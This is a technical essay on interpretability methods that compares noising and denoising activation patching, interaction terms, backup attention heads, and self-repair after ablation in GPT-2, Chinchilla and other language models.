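Adding random noise to an activation shows how sensitive the output is to changes in it, but it isn't a good way to measure the activation's contribution. In the invented example, noise with a mean of zero would raise the outcome as often as it lowered it, so the average effect would be zero.

Noise has been more useful for altering the input when no counterpart is available. Meng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 to find where a model retrieves facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as *Eiffel Tower*, then restored internal activations from the clean run to see which ones brought back the answer *Paris*. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) follows Meng and colleagues in setting the amount of noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. According to Heimersheim and Nanda,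 the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise.

Li and Janson repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL, with a learned constant in place of the noisy subject. Noise reduced the probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant reduced it to 8.7%. The constant also showed more precisely where recall happens. Restoring the clean values in the most effective group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so noise had made apparently unimportant layers look somewhat useful.

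Scaling multiplies the activation by a chosen factor to test whether a neuron can increase or decrease a behaviour. Halving the invented neuron's activation subtracts 1.0 and doubling it adds 2.0. By the same arithmetic, multiplying it by 15 would add 28, but a real network is unlikely to stay linear that far. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the standard ablations as uncalibrated doses of one intervention. It reports that responses were nearly linear while the altered unit stayed between its values on two matched inputs, then levelled off beyond the second value.

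### Needed or enough

With a matched pair, the researcher must also choose between noising and denoising. Noising puts the unit's value from the altered run into the clean run. If this breaks the behaviour, the clean value was necessary, given that everything else was clean. Denoising puts the unit's clean value into the altered run. If this restores the behaviour, the clean value was sufficient, given the rest of the altered run.

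Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two units, A and B, that feed a third. If the behaviour requires both A and B, noising either one breaks it, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other still has its altered value. A researcher who only denoised would conclude that neither unit matters.

Now suppose that either A or B can produce the behaviour alone. Denoising either one restores it, but noising either one has no effect while the other still works. Here it is noising that misses both units. (The two directions give different effect sizes for the same reason, an interaction between the unit and the rest of the run.)

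A successful denoising result can also conceal earlier steps, because restoring a late neuron can be enough to restore a behaviour even when most of the computation took place before it. In another invented circuit from the guide, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. An attention head copies information about *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, where a neuron combines the two words and promotes *Prize*. The altered prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied. Denoising the head does not, because the word *Peace* is still missing.

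Changing one neuron among thousands seldom restores or removes a behaviour on its own, so researchers usually report how much the intervention changed the outcome.

### States that no input produces

A replacement value that is ordinary for one neuron can be impossible in combination with the values of other neurons. Suppose two neurons are always both high or both low. Setting one high and the other low gives each an ordinary value, but no input produces that pair, and training never adjusted the later layers to handle it.

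Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that this problem is hard to avoid. If the possible states of two neurons form a disc of radius *r* around the origin, one input can give the state (*r*, 0) and another (0, *r*), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem, because it contains every combination of the neurons' individual values. It is implausible that every combination is possible for neurons that respond to the same text.

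This proof shows that using counterpart values can at most make unnatural states rarer or milder, although Han and colleagues write that it avoids them. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that patching tends to disturb the model less than ablation does.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three popular intervention methods in language models. They added the average difference between two conditions to the residual stream, passed activations through a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features), and used distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations and swaps values along them. For each method, they calculated how far the altered states, as a group, would have to move to match the natural ones. This distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. None of the three methods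 replaces a single neuron's value, so the experiments don't show how large the problem is for single-neuron interventions.

An unnatural state is not always harmful. If the next layer's weights map the direction of the change to zero, the layer's output stays the same. But the state can mislead researchers if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a tiny network with three ReLU units that assigns an input to class A when the sum of the units is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class-B inputs changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that she had found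 how the network recognises class A.

They show that the false effect disappears when the altered state is moved to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class-A states. But in this example that point is the midpoint of the two class-A states. Its score under the network's weights is exactly zero, so the network doesn't assign it to class A either. An average of natural states can be unnatural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

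A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, even though that level of context signal would not produce C naturally. Ruling out such pathways would mean testing every possible context.

One proposed way to keep altered states closer to natural ones is to add a penalty while distributed alignment search learns its directions. When a swap is meant to produce a state with certain properties, the penalty increases with the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states that have those properties. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the altered states more natural without reducing the accuracy of the intervention. In a simulated task, a modified version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to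 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has limits. It reduces harmless departures from the network's natural states as well as harmful ones, doesn't rule out active hidden pathways, and in its modified form has worked only in simple simulations. It also can't be applied directly to a swap at a chosen neuron, because the direction and the new value are both fixed, which leaves nothing to learn. For such experiments, it is more useful to follow their other advice, which is to report how far the intervention moves the network from those states and to repeat the intervention in different contexts.

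### One word position or all of them

Changing a neuron's activation at one word position tests only whether the information passes through the neuron at that position, and the result can differ elsewhere in the sentence. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLP blocks in the middle layers at the subject's tokens. Guo and colleagues, who intervened only at the final token, found an important block in the first layer, and they present the two results as complementary. A null result at one position therefore doesn't rule the neuron out, because the information may pass through it at another.

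Changing the neuron at every position comes closer to permanently switching it off. It also disrupts any unrelated function the neuron has elsewhere in the text, which makes a large effect harder to interpret. Zero or a learned constant is easy to apply at every position, but values from a counterpart text require the two texts to line up, and in GPT-style models they change nothing before the first word that differs.

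The replacement should follow from the question:

| Question | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| What would the model do without this neuron? | Zero, at every position |
| What does the neuron add here beyond its usual contribution? | Mean over a stated set of inputs |
| Does the output depend on the neuron carrying information about this input? | Values from many random inputs |
| Is the neuron needed for a behaviour that distinguishes two inputs? | Altered value, placed in the clean run |
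| Is the neuron enough to restore that behaviour? | Clean value, placed in the altered run |
| How well could the model do the task without the neuron's information? | Learned constant |
| How sensitive is the output to disturbance at this neuron? | Original value plus noise |
| Can the neuron push the behaviour up or down? | Original value times several factors |

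## Why single-neuron effects mislead when neurons interact

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same neuron. The gap between the two results is worth calculating because it measures how much the neuron's effect depends on activity in the rest of the network.

### Two on/off neurons

In one of the two small circuits from the previous section, the behaviour needs either neuron A or neuron B, and in the other it needs both. Each circuit outputs 1 or 0. The clean input turns both neurons on, and the altered input turns both off.

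| Intervention | Either is enough | Only both together work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one neuron from the clean run | costs 0 | costs 1 |
| Restore one neuron in the altered run | gains 1 | gains 0 |
| Remove both neurons from the clean run | costs 1 | costs 1 |

If either of two neurons can produce an output alone, removing just one changes nothing, so each seems to contribute nothing even though removing both eliminates the output. If the output requires both neurons, removing either one eliminates it, so each seems responsible for the whole output, and the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both. Single removals can therefore understate or overstate the neurons' combined effect, and a researcher who has only those results can't tell which has happened.

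### The interaction term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a general formula for this gap. In their notation *a* is the clean input (not an activation, as it was earlier), *a′* is the altered input, and *M* is the component under test. *Y*(*a*) is the outcome on the clean input, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) is the outcome on the clean input when *M* takes its value from the altered one. Noising measures *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)). Denoising measures *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*), the pure indirect effect. The two are related by

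$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \mathrm{INT}$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Writing out both sides and canceling terms proves this. INT, the interaction, is how much more the component's value matters in the clean run than in the altered run.

In the network where either neuron is enough, the four outcomes in the formula are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The pure indirect effect of 1 and the interaction of −1 add up to a noising effect of 0. In the network that needs both neurons, the outcomes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so INT = +1. The pure indirect effect is 0, so the noising effect is 1. The results for both networks match the table.

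The same four outcomes split the total effect into the pure indirect effect, the direct effect and the interaction (INT). In the earlier nurse example, the direct and indirect effects added up to about five less than the total effect of 93.8, and the interaction is the difference.

### Why transformers interact by default

Patching changes what one component adds to the residual stream, but the rest of the stream goes around the component and still reflects the original input. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this part the bypass. For an attention head, it includes the outputs of the other heads in the layer, and for an MLP neuron it would include those of the other neurons in the block. Later layers take the sum of the component's output and the bypass as input. These layers are nonlinear because they compute attention weights, rescale the stream and apply functions such as Swish, so the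 effect of one contribution usually depends on the other.

Suppose a later neuron multiplies a reading from *M* by a reading from the bypass. The altered input sets both readings to 0, and the clean input sets both to 2. The four combinations of clean and altered readings give products of 4, 0, 0 and 0, so INT is 4. If the clean input set both readings to 1 instead, INT would be 1, so halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter.

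The general result has the same form. If $\delta_M$ is the change in what the component writes when the input is switched, and $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the region between the four runs. It describes how curved the later layers' response is. For an MLP neuron, $\delta_M$ is the change in activation times the neuron's output vector. With curvature held constant, the interaction grows with the product of the two changes, while a neuron's ordinary effect grows roughly in proportion to its own change. Closely matched inputs therefore make the interaction smaller in relative terms as well as absolute ones.

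INT is zero if switching the input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if the effects of the two changes add up in the later layers. Models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformer weights, often meet one of these conditions because Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models, which researchers use to benchmark methods for finding mechanisms. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. Good results on these models are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interaction.

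### A circuit with backup heads

The best-documented example in a real language model involves attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is *Mary*, the indirect object. Li and Janson later tested their learned constant on the same task. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

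They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together form a circuit that carries it out. Duplicate-token heads detect directly that *John* occurs twice, and induction heads detect it with help from previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn the attention of the name movers away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to, which counteracts the name movers.

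Because each group contains several similar heads, Wang and colleagues checked for missing ones by removing all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now supplying the name. The researchers called the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names, and two copied *John*, the wrong answer.

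Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured noising and denoising effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 sentence pairs. Each altered sentence kept the template but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. In the table, L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks run from the most positive effect to the most negative.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
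|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9's clean output in a sentence about unrelated people increases the model's preference for *Mary* more than restoring any other head does, but replacing its output in the original sentence (noising) reduces that preference by only 0.294. L9H6 ranks second when heads are restored and 142nd when they are noised, and the model does slightly better on the task without its normal output.

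L8H6 and L5H5 show the reverse. They matter a great deal in the original sentence, but restoring either one alone in the altered sentence has almost no effect. They steer attention away from *John*, which probably can't make the model output *Mary* when neither name appears in the sentence.

These figures are averages over very different cases. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across sentence pairs was larger than its mean. The algebra applies to any unit, including a single MLP neuron, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured heads rather than individual neurons, so these figures don't show how large the interaction is for a typical neuron.

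For whole rankings, the agreement between noising and denoising depends heavily on the task and the altered input:

| Task | Model | What changes in the altered input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One noun, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | The person described | 0.603 |
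| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | All names, and none repeats | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | All names, and none repeats | 0.15 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between inputs, since similar inputs leave little room for interaction. The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small support this best, because they share a model and a task. But those results differ in more than distance. When the names trade places, one of them still occurs twice, so the heads that detect repetition perform the same function in both sentences. The number of altered words doesn't predict the correlation either, because the agreement and gender-bias tasks each change a single word.

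The rank correlation of 0.15 for GPT-2 medium doesn't seem to come from a wholly different way of doing the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in that model, where it also detects a repeated name, inhibits it and then moves the other name. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and the order of heads with effects near zero is probably not very stable. Some of the disagreement may therefore concern heads that hardly affect the task.

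### Removing several components at once

Interaction can even make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 circuit heads, using values from the altered sentence, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads. The larger ablation did less harm in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

This happens because the other 118 heads can help or hurt the task depending on whether the circuit heads are intact, so a single number can't describe their effect. Ablating only these 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which means they help while the circuit is working. Once the circuit heads have been ablated, also ablating the other 118 raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name in that state.

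Knocking out MLP blocks in GPT-2 small also has a different effect when they are removed together. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task after they knocked out any one MLP block other than the first, but not after they knocked out all eleven later blocks. That failure is unsurprising, since removing eleven of the twelve blocks is drastic, but the single knockouts did not reveal it.

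Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a milder case on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. Ablating the block MLP1 lowered the score for sensible years by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 0.22 more than the sum, so each block matters more once the other is gone. For MLP0 and MLP2, ablating both lowered the score by 0.39 less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if MLP2 uses MLP0's output, since ablating MLP0 already spoils part of MLP2's input.

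(The paper gives these gaps between joint and summed costs the opposite signs from INT. Two components that can replace each other have a negative INT but a joint cost above the sum.)

Redundancy also weakens a common test of a proposed circuit, which is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, each will pass this test on its own, even though it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up whole functional groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between the circuit and the model of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.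 So the circuit's 26 heads reproduce 87% of the model's performance by themselves but don't fully explain how it does the task.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose two neurons each triple the ratio of *he* to *she*, whatever the other one does. Vig and colleagues measure an effect as the factor by which the ratio changes, minus 1. Each neuron then has an effect of 3 − 1 = 2, and the two together have an effect of 9 − 1 = 8. The separate effects add up to only 4, so half of the joint effect is interaction. If we instead measure an effect as the natural logarithm of the factor, each neuron has an effect of 1.10 and the two together have an effect of 2.20, so there is no interaction.

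A change of scale can even reverse the sign of the interaction. In the nurse example, which includes two invented runs, the interaction is about +5.1 on the ratio scale but −0.09 when we take logarithms of the same four ratios. The order of the two effects also reverses. Noising has the larger effect on the ratio scale (5.2, compared with 0.15 for denoising) but the smaller effect on the log scale (0.06, compared with 0.14).

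Some interactions remain under any change of scale. In the network where either neuron is enough, removing A changes the outcome only when B is off. Relabelling the outcomes can't create a difference where there was none, so A's effect depends on B on any scale. The same is true if a neuron raises the outcome in one state of the network and lowers it in another, provided the new scale keeps the outcomes in order.

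When an interaction depends on the scale, Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason to measure it in logits. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference but can't easily multiply it by 1.5. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. An interaction measured in logits is therefore more likely than one measured in probabilities to reflect the network's computation rather than the choice of scale.

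Vig and colleagues interpret the gap between the joint effect of GPT-2's neurons on gender bias and the sum of their separate effects as synergy. But the scale could also produce a gap. If the neurons don't interact on the log scale, their effects on the ratio multiply. A neuron with effect *e* multiplies the ratio by 1 + *e*, which is never more than exp(*e*), so in that case effects that sum to *S* can produce a joint effect of at most exp(*S*) − 1. The last column gives this ceiling for each model.

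| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ceiling if effects only multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7 |
| Extra-large | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 |

Multiplication could more than account for the joint effect in the distilled model. It could account for about half of the effect in GPT-2 small and less than a tenth in the two largest models.

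However, the ceiling holds for a single prompt, and the published figures are averages over thousands. Because the exponential rises so steeply, variation between prompts raises the average ceiling. If the separate effects summed to 2.6 on half of the prompts and to 5.4 on the rest, they would still average 4.0, but the average ceiling would be about 116. Moderate variation could therefore explain the puzzle in GPT-2 small. In the large model, the variation would have to be much more extreme.

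The embedding layer may strengthen the case for interaction. Its 768 coordinates reproduce the full joint effect by themselves, so the sum of their single effects is the right number to compare with 112.3. If neurons in later layers contribute a positive share of the 4.0, the embedding's own sum is smaller, which leaves more for interaction to explain. An easy way to settle the matter would be to add up each neuron's change in the log ratio for each prompt and compare the sum with the joint change. Until someone does that, the published figures show that single effects were a poor guide to the joint effect on the ratio scale, but they don't establish that neurons in GPT-2 amplify one another.

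The scale also weakens the contrast with attention heads, whose separate effects on Winobias nearly added up to their joint effect, because those effects were small. If the heads combined purely by multiplication to give a joint effect of 0.25, the size of the total effect in GPT-2 small, the sum of their separate effects would be at most about a tenth lower. The heads might therefore combine in much the same way as the neurons and still look additive.

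### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces these difficulties to the counterfactual theory of causation behind the experiments. Under this theory, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either rock had been missing, the other would still have broken the bottle, so by this test neither rock mattered. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

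Single-neuron effects can mislead when two neurons drive a third one that saturates. Suppose the third neuron applies a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is −2 by default, and each of the two neurons adds 5 when active. Its output is 0.12 with neither active, 0.95 with one active, and almost exactly 1 with both. Removing one neuron when both are active lowers the output by only about 0.05, while activating one when neither is active raises it by 0.83. A researcher who keeps only neurons whose removal has a large effect would discard both.

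In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Mueller sees the backup name movers as a case of this, since the working name movers suppress the backups' contribution, which appears only once the working ones are gone. He writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss, because with a perfect backup, like Billy's rock, ablation would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backups in language models tend to be imperfect, so ablation usually still finds the main component but understates its importance.

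Pre-emption is easier to investigate than simultaneous causes, because the researcher can ablate the components she has already found and look for new ones. With simultaneous causes, she has no such starting point. More varied data can sometimes help. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which promote the names of countries. The two would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but questions that involve only geography or only politics would distinguish them.

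A search among thousands of neurons is likely to miss a few, and Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablating one neuron at a time will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. This would be a serious gap for fairness work, because a bias that several neurons encode redundantly would be hard to find and would survive the removal of any one of them.

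A stronger objection is that effects in networks are matters of degree. Several neurons may push an output in the same direction, but each normally adds a measurable amount. Mueller acknowledges that multiple causes in networks are often additive, and that when he wrote, nobody had shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He replies that researchers usually treat measured effects below some cutoff as irrelevant, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

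The later figures for L9H9 come close to the case he describes. Its clean output alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, while removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.294. These two numbers don't show what makes up for the missing head. It could be other heads that were already active, backups that respond to its removal, or a change in the negative name movers.

Mueller also warns against assuming that if one thing affects a second, and the second affects a third, then the first must affect the third. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes her duck, and ducking saves her life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved her life. Likewise, a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that matters for the output, yet have little effect on the output itself because its other effects cancel that influence. A researcher who scores neurons only by their effect on the output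 may therefore miss those that help produce an important neuron's activation.

Mueller found such steps in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had identified an internal feature that continues numbered lists, but the published circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller used that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer, and found a sequence of earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

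### Measuring interaction instead of eliminating it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tried two ways to keep interaction from distorting the ranking of heads. The first was to rank heads by the pure indirect effect, which leaves out the interaction term. This returns the name mover L9H9 to first place but pushes down the nine heads that detect repeated names. All nine are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by noising, but the pure indirect effect keeps only L5H5 there, at rank 19, and puts the lowest of the nine at rank 139. The second way was to use an altered sentence that is closer to the original. When the two names trade places, the interaction nearly disappears, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26.

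They conclude that researchers should measure and report interaction, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, which linked alcohol to more infection in younger people and less in older ones. An average over all ages would hide this difference. Measuring interaction is practical in a network because the two unpatched runs can be reused for every component. After that, each component takes two runs per sentence pair, while noising alone takes one.

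A single interaction term doesn't identify which components a head interacts with, because it describes the head's interaction with everything else combined. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have a negative INT, which suggests that they could stand in for the name movers, but their effects hardly change when the name movers are ablated. L10H2, another backup head, has an INT of only −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 under the same ablation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the terms in this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already established the heads' roles by removing whole groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that other models and tasks may not divide into such clear groups.

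Mueller recommends testing each neuron in both directions, by ablating it where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not, and counting it as relevant if either test has an effect. This finds both neurons in each of the two-neuron networks, but it can fail with three. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three neurons are on, and all three are on in the clean run and off in the altered run. Removing one neuron from the clean run leaves two on, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one in the altered run leaves the output at 0, because one isn't enough. INT is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The ablation effect, the restoration effect and INT are therefore all zero for every neuron, even though the three neurons fully determine the output.

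Detecting an interaction between two neurons requires an experiment that changes both together. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and therefore about 680 million pairs, each of which would need its own run on every prompt. So researchers have to rely on shortcuts, such as building up a set one neuron at a time or averaging a neuron's effect over many random states of the others, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

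## Compensation after a neuron is removed

After Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads compensated for most of the lost performance. Researchers call this self-repair, but they disagree about whether the network repairs anything.

### Comparing the expected loss with the observed one

A unit adds a vector to the residual stream, which raises or lowers the score of each possible next word. The unit's direct contribution to the correct word's score is this vector multiplied by the weights the model uses to score that word, with the final normalisation held fixed. Later layers also take the vector as input and may change their outputs in response, but the direct contribution excludes those changes. (The gender study used "direct effect" more broadly, to cover every route around the neuron.)

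Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation by comparing the direct contribution with what happens when they remove the unit:

$$\text{compensation} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose a unit contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit. If nothing else changed, removing the unit would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result would mean that the removal lowered the logit by more than 0.5, probably because later layers depended on the unit's output.

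The result is a net figure, so 0.3 could also be 0.5 of compensation minus 0.2 of damage elsewhere. The method is also of little use in early layers, where units have large effects through later layers but contribute very little directly.

Two mechanisms could produce the 0.3, and a single removal gives the same numbers for both. One is a backup that contributes nothing until the unit is removed and then supplies 0.3, in which case the observed loss of 0.2 understates how much the unit was contributing. The other is a later neuron that always subtracts 0.3 in response to the unit's 0.5, so removing the unit also ends the subtraction. In that case, the unit's net contribution to the output is exactly 0.2, and 0.5 overstates its importance.

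### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last word of each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts. They recorded every layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

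McGrath et al. expected removing a layer to have an effect at least as large as the layer's direct contribution to the output, since the removal could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the effect was smaller. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

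Late MLP layers also compensated, by lowering the score of the top answer less than they did in the normal run. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from this weaker suppression by MLP layers, and a straight line relating compensation to direct contribution explained 92% of the variance. So even in the study that named the Hydra effect, much of the compensation came from reduced suppression of the answer rather than from other components taking over the removed one's role.

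Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any one. But the Chinchilla model compensated even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it.

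### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text from the models' training data. Models from several families compensated for the loss of many late heads, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this compensation, or self-repair, is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

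Some heads in the last layer also showed compensation, even in a model where no other head or MLP neuron could respond to them. The remaining candidate was the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to the stream's length. A head that contributes strongly to the right word tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S′*, which enlarges everything that is left:

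$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale produces almost all the compensation in the earlier example, without any response from later heads or neurons.

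Rushing and Nanda studied one head of the language model Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Zeroing the head made *S*/*S′* greater than 1 on all of these tokens, mean ablation did so on 98.75%, and random replacements did so on 90.66%. They estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but treat this as a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the compensation, which is a different quantity. They suggest either holding the normalisation fixed during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

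They traced another part of the compensation to a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed one late attention head and examined the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. In over 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's contribution by itself. In Pythia-160M, most of the top compensating neurons had been lowering the correct word's score, and lowered it less once the head was removed.

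But different neurons compensated on different text. No neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens studied. So a researcher probably couldn't find the compensating neurons once and hold them fixed in every later experiment.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss why networks might have real backups. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. A later head that can copy a name will therefore do so if an earlier head has not. They note in support that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text with no ablation. They also report, as evidence against the hypothesis, that induction heads don't seem to have backups, and complex circuits may take too many resources to repeat in several layers.

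If opposing neurons are part of the normal computation, opposition should also appear in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, most clearly in the first two-thirds of the network. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost in proportion.

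This happens even when the network is intact, but it can't explain all compensation, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads.

### Every replacement value as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that most of what researchers call self-repair is opposition that was there all along. Their argument starts from the replacement value. Every value that a researcher could give a neuron lies somewhere on a scale defined by the neuron's activations on two matched inputs:

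$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here *v* is the inserted value, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's two normal activations, and Δ is its activation on the counterpart minus its activation on the original input. The result, λ, is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, −1 gives it its activation from the counterpart, and 0 sets it to the midpoint.

The hypothetical neuron from the discussion of replacement values had an activation of 4.0 on the *nurse* sentence and 3.0 on the *man* sentence, so *m* is 3.5 and Δ is −1. Zeroing the neuron gives λ = 2 × (3.5 − 0) / (−1) = −7.

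| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 3.5 | 0 |
| Value from the *man* sentence | 3.0 | −1 |
| Average over ordinary text | 1.0 | −5 |
| Zero | 0.0 | −7 |

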